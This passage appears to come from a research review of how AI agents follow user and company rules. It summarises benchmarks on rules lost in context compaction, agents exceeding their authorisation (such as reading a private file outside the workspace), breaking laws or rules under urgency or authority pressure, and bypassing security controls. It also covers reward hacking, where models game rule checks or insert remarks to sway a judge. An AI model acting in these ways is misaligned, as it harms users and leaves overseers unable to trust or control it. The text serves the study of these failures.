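The average rise was 50 points for company rules and 6 points for safety norms. Models often refuse unsafe requests even without a written rule, so losing the rule changes little, and the smaller rise doesn't show that summaries kept the safety norms. A safety test that covers only widely shared norms could therefore miss most of the problem.

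### How far the 30% figure applies

Chen's sessions were short and scripted, and each ended with a request designed to elicit a violation. The summaries were deliberately short. When Chen reduced their length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The study has a single author, and its main experiment ran each task only three times per model. It shows that compaction can cause violations, but the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

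Chen reproduced the effect with the context managers of some existing agent frameworks. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek V4 broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. These runs still used Chen's own scenarios.

Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The researchers triggered compaction at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens and checked which of the rules each summary still stated:

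| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Across the three models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule stays missing from later summaries. But part of the increase may come from the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five, so the later summaries come mostly from models that lose more rules.

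The missing rules did not explain why agents cheated in this benchmark. Where they cheated, they began before the first compaction.

Results were better in real sessions. Salle and colleagues took 44 Claude Code sessions from a public collection and found 269 user instructions still in force when compaction occurred. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from the files it has written, but an instruction to pause for review usually exists only in the conversation.

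This 81% is far above the average of 17% that Wang and colleagues report. Their average covers eight ways of compacting, two of which do not use an LLM to write a summary and kept almost nothing. Most of the others used fairly small models. The researchers also inserted each rule only once, at the start of a long, unrelated history. In 126 cases where the rule came from a real software request, the best method still kept it in only 28.6%.

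How many rules survive depends heavily on the summarising model and its prompt. Even with the same model and prompt, results can vary widely between types of conversation. GPT-5.4 mini with the OpenClaw prompt preserved 98% of rules in research sessions but only 6.7% in long chats that moved between topics. None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's results suggest that better models may lose fewer rules, but operators would have to check this with their own harness and prompt.

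### Rules that survive in a damaged form

A summary can also mention a rule but change its meaning. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, requires a rule to reach the model present, sound and correctly bound, and names a failure for each:

- **Eviction:** the rule is missing.
- **Weakening:** the new wording permits something the original forbade. "Delete release files only if the check succeeds" might become "clean up files when appropriate".
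- **Misbinding:** the wording survives but now applies to the wrong person, object or condition.

The one-time exception in the email example could easily cause the second failure. If a summary recorded that the user wanted the reminder sent without approval but left out that approval was otherwise required, the agent could mistake the exception for the general rule.

Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, while simulating increasing pressure on the available space. Rules in a protected system message survived at every level of pressure. When the same rules were part of the ordinary history, both OpenHands methods for shortening the history lost or weakened them in every case once other material filled the space. The original recordings used at most 11% of the space, so the replay does not show how often this happens in practice.

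A lost rule does not always lead to a violation. In 90 further runs with five models, the rule was missing or damaged 20 times, but no agent proposed a forbidden action. This may be because the tool descriptions contained hints about the policy in every run. Chen's agents probably had fewer such hints, and in the final requests they were asked directly for the forbidden action.

### Pinning

Chen's remedy keeps rules out of the summarising process. The harness copies each rule into a separate store, reinserts the exact text after every compaction, and checks that the new prompt contains it. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models.

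The pinned text was short, averaging about 47 tokens, or less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning also did not make agents too cautious. In a test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or spending less than the limit, agents with pinned rules completed 99%, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in an uncompacted history.

Pinning works only for rules that someone can identify and quote, so the store will not include preferences the user has only implied. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted rules, depending on the type of conversation. In the chats where it captured 90%, asking the summariser to preserve every rule retained at most 38%. These rates do not count false entries, such as a one-off request that the small model mistakes for a lasting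 rule.

The pinned rules also have to fit in the space available. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases in which that space was limited. In 25 of them, pinning without a size check let the agent continue with some rules missing. With a check, the harness stopped in those 25 cases, which is inconvenient but lets someone shorten the rules or divide the task.

Keeping the store up to date is harder. Wang and colleagues describe how their system adds rules to its list and avoids duplicates, but not how it removes a rule the user has withdrawn. In the email example, the system could restore the summary rule after turn 15, when the user no longer wants it. A store for rules that change would need to record each rule's status, as Yang's state machine does.

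### How current harnesses preserve instruction files

Some harnesses already protect rules that are stored in files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code summarises the conversation but automatically reloads most of the material that was present at the start of the session. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) lists what happens to each kind:

| Material | After compaction |
|---|---|
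| System prompt | Continues to apply |
| Main project file and rules not tied to a path | The harness inserts them again from disk |
| Project files in subfolders and rules tied to a path | They load again when the agent reads a matching file |
| Automatically saved memory | The harness inserts it again from disk |

A rule typed into the conversation has no such protection and survives compaction only if the summary includes it. If the email agent ran in a harness like this, the user could put the approval rule in the main instruction file, which the harness reloads after every compaction. The permission to send one reminder should stay out of that file, because the harness would keep restoring it after the agent had sent the reminder.

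## Company policies and limits on what the agent may do

Most of the rules so far concerned what an agent writes. Companies and users also need to limit what an agent does, such as which refunds it approves, what it checks first and when it stops to ask. Some of these limits are set out in written policies that cover every step. Others are only implied by the wording of a request. For example, a user who asks which emails could be deleted has not asked the agent to delete them.

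### Written procedures in customer service

*TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) turns a public collection of customer-service conversations into 55 procedure documents, one for each kind of request. The documents consist of conditions nested up to four levels deep. For example, when a customer asks about an unexplained fee, the agent must verify the customer's identity and find out whether the company made a mistake. If it did, the agent removes the fee for gold and silver members, but not for bronze members or guests.

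The researchers gave six models from 2024 and 2025 three tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had these scores:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Choose the instruction that applies | 82.7% |
| Choose both the instruction and the next action | 39.5% |
| Tell compliant replies from violations (guessing would give 50%) | 76.1% |
| Write a compliant reply | 95.3% |

The 39.5% was the best result of the six, but it probably understates the model's ability, because the test accepts only the next action from the original human conversation, and there are 30 possible actions with overlapping conditions. The 95.3% is probably too high, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged that task and had misclassified about a quarter of the replies in the previous one.

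*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 132 policy cases from the same collection and tested 20 much newer models. An agent completes a case only if it reaches the right decision, makes every required look-up first, carries out the decision with the right tool, and ends the case as the policy requires, either by closing it or by transferring it to a manager. A program checks all of this. Each model handled every case 11 times, three times with a neutral customer and once with each of eight personas, such as a customer who gives up after a refusal.

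The last three columns count conversations, out of 1,452 per model, by the first thing that went wrong:

| Model | Right decision | Case completed | Wrong decision | Faulty steps | Wrong ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 94.1% | 39 | 20 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 89.9% | 66 | 43 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.3% | 87.7% | 54 | 74 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.4% | 85.8% | 38 | 82 | 86 |
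| GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% | 82.7% | 41 | 99 | 111 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.4% | 56.3% | 111 | 492 | 32 |
| MiniMax M3 | 82.2% | 22.7% | 259 | 836 | 28 |

Small differences between models may not mean much, because the test set-up varied. For instance, MiniMax M3 ran with reasoning off, and some of Claude Opus 5.5's conversations used a different simulated customer.

Most models nearly always made the right decision but lost points on the rest of the procedure. Deng and colleagues examined 3,564 conversations with faulty steps from 14 models. The agent never made a required look-up in 67.2% of them, and made it only after deciding in 27.0%. Agents mostly skipped look-ups that would not have changed the answer. For example, when the customer was neutral, agents failed to look up the customer's membership level in 451 of the 538 faulty conversations that required it. They rarely skipped checks that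 the decision depended on, such as verifying the customer's identity.

How much a skipped step matters depends on why the company requires it. If auditors rely on the record, skipping the step is a breach even when the customer gets the right answer. If the step is left over from an older workflow, the company could delete it.

The customer's behaviour affected how cases ended. In 34 cases, the agent must refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. Customers who gave up at the refusal often left before the agent had completed the remaining steps, and completion fell from 71.6% with a neutral customer to 47.7%. Customers who wanted reasons asked why the fault had occurred once the agent had approved their request. In 31.2% of these conversations, the agent passed the case to a manager although the policy required it to close the case, compared with 3.8% with a neutral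 customer.

GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of cases when customers doubted their own facts and 72.0% when they wanted reasons. The researchers had chosen personas that changed the outcome or left customers' needs unmet in a pilot test, so its completion rate would probably vary less among ordinary customers.

### Single decisions and whole conversations

Newer models do very well on single decisions taken from the τ-bench family of customer-service tasks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 17 decision points from τ-bench's retail tasks, with 68 calls per model. All three made every decision correctly and never attempted an unauthorised action.

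Whole conversations are harder for agents. In Kang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four runs on only 46% of airline tasks from τ²-bench. The models and policies differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but *PersonaChatBench* shows the same contrast within individual models. Most of an agent's mistakes in a full conversation are failures to collect the facts, notice which rule applies or finish every step.

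### Policies that contradict common sense

A company's policy can also require something that a model would not otherwise do. *GuideBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two chocolate bars with different sweeteners, one labelled "sugar-free" and the other "zero sugar". Under a guideline that every ingredient must match, they are different products. If the company changes the guideline to treat the two labels as equivalent, the agent has to count them as the same product.

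GuideBench has 1,272 tasks of seven kinds. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-R1, got 87.3% right, and GPT-4o got 86.5%. But the overall score says little about whether a model used the guidelines, because GPT-4o still got 80.9% right when the researchers removed them:

| Task | GPT-4o with guidelines | GPT-4o without |
|---|---|---|
| Matching products and prices | 84.8% | 74.7% |
| Writing summaries | 82.8% | 69.0% |
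| Judging whether a text is relevant | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| Calculating with coupons | 13.5% | 7.7% |

τ-bench had the same weakness in its retail tasks, where GPT-4o did almost as well without the policy.

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the models tested on the coupon problems, at 65.4%. Diao and colleagues examined 15 of its errors and attributed 87% to faulty logic, mainly when several coupon restrictions interacted. When they rewrote the guidelines by hand as equations, accuracy rose to 86.5%, so much of the difficulty lay in turning a written policy into the right calculation. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

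### Pressure to finish the task

The customers in these tests seldom push the agent to break a rule. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that adds this pressure. It uses 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU AI Act and security standards to build 4,128 scenarios in which a rule conflicts with finishing a task. The person making the request may say it comes from the chief executive, set a tight deadline, appeal to the agent's sympathy or leave the details vague.

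The success rate is the share of tasks that the agents finish. Compliance allows for the seriousness of each rule:

compliance rate = 1 − average over runs of (severity of the broken rules / severity of all applicable rules)

A compliance rate of 35% therefore means that agents kept about a third of the rules, weighted by severity. It does not mean that a third of the runs had no violation. Under combined pressure from authority and urgency, teams of agents built on these models scored:

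| Model | Tasks finished | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3 | 91.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-5's compliance was 99.1% without pressure, but it fell to 62.5% under urgency alone and 40.2% under an appeal to authority alone. Appeals to authority also reduced compliance the most on average across six models.

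Zhao and colleagues designed the scenarios so that success and compliance conflict, which makes it hard for an agent to score well on both. The 63-point gap between GPT-5's two scores shows which one it tends to give up when it has to choose. It doesn't measure how often GPT-5 breaks rules in routine work. An appeal to authority also raises the question of who may change a rule. A chief executive can waive some company policies but not a privacy law, and an agent often can't check who is writing. Most of the models are now old.

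### Agents told to obey the law

Aithos, a research foundation, runs a public test called LARA, which places agents in simulated businesses and gives them instructions they can't follow without breaking EU law. A panel of LLM judges reads the record and decides whether the agent took the prohibited action. The first evaluation, in May 2026, ran more than 3,000 tests on 12 models, according to Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act*. The foundation reported in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* that even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the law in 46% of cases.

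Critics replied that nobody had told the agents to follow EU law, so the foundation reran the scenarios with a stronger system prompt and published the results in a forum post, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026). The new prompt named the jurisdiction, told the agent to obey EU law and its provider's usage policy, quoted the relevant legal text and gave examples of violations, including the ones in the scenarios. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%.

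The company that told the agents to obey the law had also asked for the illegal act, though the title suggests that they broke the law on their own initiative. In one scenario, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A reader made this objection under the post, and another replied that such contradictions are realistic, because a legal department might write the system prompt while a marketing team assigns the work.

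The study is good evidence that agents often follow a specific request over a general instruction to obey the law when the two conflict, but not that they break the law when the company asks only for lawful work. A company that relies on a line in the system prompt to catch its own staff's unlawful requests should still expect that line to fail often.

The foundation also checked the original runs against the usage policies of the models' own providers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a prohibited action in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%, and nine of 16 models did so in most of their runs. This evidence is weaker than the legal results because most of the policies are terms for customers, not commitments about the model's behavior. The policy verdicts are also the judges' raw scores, while a compliance lawyer helped verify the legal verdicts.

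### The authorization contract

Users rarely write a policy before they hand over a task. They make a request, and the agent has to infer how much it may do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, published a test of this in October 2026, called AuthorizationBench. It describes each task by an authorization contract with three parts:

A = (I, C, O)

- **I** is the user's instruction.
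- **C** is a list of completion criteria.
- **O** is a list of actions that the user did not authorise.

A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C, and it exceeds the agent's authority if it includes any action in O. The researchers judge the two separately. In the email example, I could be a request to suggest which messages to delete, C a list of suggestions and O the deletion of any message. An agent that gives the user a good list and also deletes three old advertisements has completed the task and exceeded its authority, even if the user would never miss them. The deletions in the OpenClaw case would also exceed the agent's authority.

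The benchmark starts from 44 documented cases, taken from forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers, in which an agent went beyond what a user had authorised. A further 242 tasks vary the setting, the possible harm or the pressure on the agent in these cases, for a total of 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare. The pressure can come from the user's wording or from something the agent encounters during the task, such as a file, a saved note or a message from another person. Most of this pressure is ordinary, but some tasks contain malicious text meant to make the agent overstep.

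The test environment does not block unauthorised actions, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. The agent can always finish the task without taking an unauthorised action. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, agrees to proposals within the task and refuses others, but does not state the agent's limits unless asked.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. They ran each of the 286 tasks once in all 24 combinations, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs. A person labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on authority in 97.

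### How often agents exceeded their authority

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. For some models, the rate also varied by harness. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and in 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) included an unauthorised action, almost exactly the same as the rate across all runs. Some agents took unauthorised actions without finishing the task. In one run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there, then ran out of steps.

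Zhang and colleagues also made several comparisons:

| Comparison | Runs outside authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action directly harmful or not (91 matched pairs) | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious text or ordinary pressure (87 matched pairs) | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Across the 12 combinations of model and harness, its effect ranged from −5.9 to +5.6 points, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Reasoning helped much more in ComplexIF, probably because a model could check its draft against explicit rules, which it can't do when it has misread how much the user allowed.

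The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance. But tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of the overstepping, which a safety test that checks only for damage would miss. The difference between malicious text and ordinary pressure is statistically significant. Developers train models to resist injected commands, which may be why the models did worse under ordinary pressure.

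The researchers write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The data do not support this for everyday use, because every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped. However, the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so agents may have overstepped in other ways too. The tasks are also short, and the rate could be quite different over a long session.

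### Whether asking the user prevents overstepping

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. Asking may not have caused the lower rate, because the agents chose when to ask and those runs may already have differed from the others.

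The odds of overstepping were 0.140 / 0.860 ≈ 0.163 with a question and 0.216 / 0.784 ≈ 0.276 without one, a ratio of 0.59. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, the ratio was 0.60, so these four factors explain almost none of the association.

Tasks within the same area can still differ in how obvious the limit is. Suppose that asking has no effect at all, and that half of the tasks have an obvious limit and half do not:

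| Type of task | Agent asks | Agent oversteps, whether it asks or not |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious limit | 50% | 10% |
| Unclear limit | 10% | 28% |

Most of the questions would then come from the easier tasks:

- With a question: (0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 28%) / 0.6 = 13.0%
- Without a question: (0.5 × 10% + 0.9 × 28%) / 1.4 ≈ 21.6%

These figures were invented on the assumption that asking has no effect, yet they nearly match the real result. An experiment could settle this by requiring agents to ask in a random half of runs on the same tasks. Asking probably helps somewhat, since the simulated user refuses any unauthorised proposal. Real users may be less dependable because they can be away from the screen or approve requests out of habit.

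### When an agent should ask first

An agent that asked about everything would be of little use, even though it would never overstep. DelegationBench tests when models act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Pochampally tested ten models five times on each scenario and compared their choices with the majority view of three computer-science students.

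| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |

The students' judgments are a weak standard. They were unanimous on only 79 of the scenarios, and other users might judge the scenarios differently. High agreement with the students also doesn't prove good judgment, because a simple keyword rule written by Pochampally agreed with them more often than eight of the ten models did.

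The 48 matched pairs of scenarios are more informative, because the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user has asked for this in one scenario and only for a review of the calendar in the other. When the user had not asked for the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The share of students' votes for acting fell less, from 80.6% to 52.8%. Models also acted less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 points, but whether other people would see the result made little difference. About half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other respect, so those effects are less certain.

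These answers make the models look stricter than people about unrequested actions, which seems inconsistent with the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench. A second experiment suggests why. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with tools, and every model asked the user less often than when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

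In the tasks, the models did not see the proposed action and had to come up with their own, so some may have chosen a milder one that needed no permission. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because they still used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs. The response format also changed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Still, the results show that a company should not rely on a model's answers about hypothetical actions to predict when it will ask for permission.

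Clear rules made it much easier to decide whether to act or ask. When a written policy settled the question, the three models that Pochampally tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask) of 97.3% to 100%. Their few errors were all unnecessary questions. The email user's approval rule is similarly clear, so it should be easier for an agent to apply than a vague request to tidy the inbox. However, the test cases were short and did not test whether an agent would still follow the rule many turns later.

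### What users complain about

Reports from users show which of these failures people notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used an LLM to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, which gave 6,623 reports in 4,367 posts. They sorted these into 23 categories, including:

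| Complaint | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail at tasks. They also don't show that acting without asking is more than three times as common as asking too often, because users who lose files may be more likely to post about it than users who get one confirmation request too many. Most of the communities focus on coding or on running models at home, and the LLM found only about two-thirds of the complaints that human readers identified.

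Mittal and colleagues tested this limitation by surveying 73 experienced users, who read examples of the failures and said which they had experienced. The survey's ranking of the 23 failures had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), though the survey ranking is rough because each person rated only five categories. Participants also considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice, which suggests that complaints miss some of them.

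Bypassed security controls may be an example. Five of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, one of the lowest shares in the survey. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents may bypass controls where users can't see it.

### Teams of agents

Dividing a task among several agents can make rule-following worse. Zhao and colleagues ran MAC-Bench with GPT-4o in four arrangements, all under high pressure and with the same general instructions about compliance:

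| Arrangement | Tasks finished | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Agents that debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Agents with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| A hierarchy of agents | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The researchers suggest that each agent in the hierarchy focused on its own part and none kept track of the whole policy. They call this responsibility diffusion, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. The four frameworks also had different built-in prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of working in a team.

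The team of debating agents, though, complied nearly as well as the single agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents could spot violations before acting.

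## Ways to make agents follow rules more reliably

Developers can train a model to follow rules, improve the text of the rules, remind the agent of them during a task, or check its actions before they take effect. Users can also set their own permissions for the agent. These methods act at different points, so each addresses different failures.

### Training with rules that a program can check

Reinforcement learning, which is also the last step of StateIF's training, makes the responses that earn above-average rewards more likely. When programs can check the rules, the reward can be the share of rules that the response follows:

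reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Each v is 1 or 0, as in the all-rules pass rate. Developers can instead give a reward of 1 when the response follows every rule and 0 otherwise.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes drawbacks of both rewards. If every response to a hard prompt breaks some rule, the all-or-nothing reward is always 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The averaged reward gives partial credit but doesn't show which rule the response broke. Suppose a user wants an answer in French, under 100 words, that mentions the price. A short French answer without the price scores 2/3, and so does a short English answer with it.

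Their method keeps the all-or-nothing reward but reuses some failed responses. It deletes the broken rules from the instruction and counts the response as a success for the shorter instruction. The French answer without the price becomes a correct example for an instruction that doesn't require the price.

A larger problem is that these programs check whether the response follows the rules but not whether it answers the question. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and replied only with "No." and the numbers 0 to 4. The checking program accepted this, but LLM judges rated its quality 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the rule.

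Training on such checks made the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues tested five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results on IFBench:

| Version | Responses that follow the rules | Answer quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Trained on the program's checks | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

The researchers call their correction CALIF. Before training, the model answers each request twice, once with the rules and once without. They measure how likely the original model would be to write each answer if it saw only the request. During training, a response that follows at least one rule gets a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls between those two values. A response above the range gets no bonus, because highly predictable text is often repetition. CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain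 in rule-following.

The benefits of ordinary program-checked training also carried over poorly to other kinds of rules. On three benchmarks with broader rules, models trained this way beat the originals on only 14 of 45 measures, compared with 40 for CALIF.

### Training with rubrics

A rubric is a list of yes/no questions about a response, which can cover rules that no program can check. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, introduced a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by people, and a training method for Llama 4 Maverick:

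1. One model learns from human examples to write rubrics for new prompts.
2. Another model learns from human verdicts to judge responses. Training raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, about the same as o3-mini (0.723).
3. The model being trained earns a reward only if the judge accepts every item.

The model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which influenced the judge. He et al. stopped this by adding two items to every rubric, one checking that the response was free of such remarks and the other checking that it was complete.

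*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger programme at Amazon that trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air-Base in eight stages. The instruction-following stage used about 14,000 single prompts, each with two to six rules that a program could check, and 13,000 conversations. In the conversations, an LLM playing the user added rules, revised earlier ones and tried to make the assistant fail. Programs checked whatever they could, and an LLM judged the rest. A response again had to pass every item to earn a reward.

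These are the scores before and after each kind of training:

| Benchmark | Llama 4 Maverick | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 89.9 → 90.0 | 90.5 → 94.5 |
| IFBench | – | 63.8 → 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 51.4 → 58.1 | 45.5 → 62.9 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 → 40.3 | 31.1 → 55.8 |

The models and test set-ups differ, so the columns do not show which method is better. Llama 4 Maverick's largest gain on AdvancedIF was on rules in the system prompt, from 42.4 to 51.5. The same contractor wrote AdvancedIF and the training prompts, which may be why the gain on MultiChallenge was smaller.

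He and colleagues recommend the all-or-nothing reward because it gave a higher average score on AdvancedIF than partial credit (58.1 against 53.6). But partial credit did better on rules carried over from earlier turns (64.4 against 56.4), so the best choice may depend on which failures matter most. They report an average of 55.7 for an equal mix of the two rewards, but its three category scores average 52.8.

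The instruction-following stage did not noticeably harm Rufus-Air's reasoning. Its score on GPQA, a science test, rose from 67.9 to 71.1, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 87.6 to 86.4. However, when Chang and colleagues included optional items in the rubrics, the model wrote long, redundant responses that tried to satisfy as many of them as possible.

The training may also have made the model's writing worse. After seven of the eight stages, Rufus-Air won 38.6% of comparisons in a creative-writing test, while the official release of GLM-4.5-Air won 60.3%. The last stage, which rewarded general quality, raised Rufus-Air's win rate to 53.0%. Any of the earlier stages could have contributed to the gap.

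### Whether these gains carry over to agents

No one has shown that instruction-following training makes agents follow rules more reliably. Chang and colleagues report that Rufus-Air scored 74.0% on τ²-bench's retail tasks after the instruction-following stage of its training and 83.8% after the next stage, which trained it to use tools. They report no agent score from before the instruction-following stage, so that stage's contribution is unknown. Success on retail tasks is also a weak measure of rule-following.

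Tool training at least did not undo the earlier gains, as the model's IFEval score rose from 94.7 to 96.2 during that stage. StateIF, which trains models to track changing rules, likewise reports results only for text. Until someone tests the same model as an agent before and after such training, better scores on text are only a promising sign.

### Keeping instruction files up to date

Most users can't train a model, but anyone can edit an instruction file. These files tend to grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the files of 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file increased by an average of 226% over the file's recorded life, and the median file ended with 39 instructions.

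People usually remove instructions in bulk. Of the instructions that were removed, 67.2% went in a mass rewrite, which cut at least three-quarters of a file's instructions at once. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first rewrite, the median file shrank by 73.1% and then grew faster than before.

Individual deletions also became less likely as an instruction aged, with the chance halving about every three saved changes to the project. If the chance starts at just under 6% and keeps halving at that rate, about three-quarters of instructions are never individually deleted. Chakrabarti's estimate is 74.5%, but it leaves out mass rewrites, so the share of instructions that stay in their files permanently could be lower.

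Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added an instruction and are then afraid to remove it. The falling deletion rate fits this explanation, and several others tested in the study fit less well. But the project histories cannot show what anyone remembered.

Chakrabarti tested the proposed solution of writing the reason beside each rule. The experiment hid the instructions in IFEval tasks and had one model rebuild them over many rounds from reports of what had gone wrong, while a second model carried out the tasks. In one version, the first model could comment on each instruction, recording which failure had prompted it and whether it had helped. The second model never saw these comments.

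After 51 rounds, the versions without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the originals, while those with comments had only 1.4% more. The second model followed 44.0% of the hidden rules in both cases.

A smaller test used files from 11 real projects and 680 pairs of a task and an instruction. A model reconstructed the missing reasons from each project's history, and another used them to prune the file:

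| Version of the file | Average instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team's rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the team's rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti reports a 17.7% improvement between the two versions of the file pruned by a model, but the gain over leaving the file alone was only 2.1 percentage points. This is consistent with McMillan's finding that file length had little effect up to 500 lines. The clearer benefit of recording the reason for a rule is that it helps people decide whether the rule still applies. Where the file and the code already disagree, it can also help to state which should take precedence.

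### Reminders during the task

An agent can also break a rule that is up to date and still in its prompt. Pinning restores a rule after compaction, but a hook can repeat it just before the relevant action. The harness runs hooks at fixed points, such as when the agent tries to finish, and a hook can add a message to the agent's prompt or refuse a tool call. In the email example, a hook could repeat the approval rule whenever the agent tries to send something.

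Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, tested hooks that repeat lessons from an agent's earlier failures. In one common failure, a coding agent started a server, confirmed that it worked and then finished, which shut the server down. Their hook works as follows:

1. It reads the task description to see whether a server has to keep running.
2. It records how the agent starts the server and whether the agent tests it afterwards.
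3. If the agent tries to finish without having done both steps properly, the hook tells it to restart the server in a separate session and test it again.
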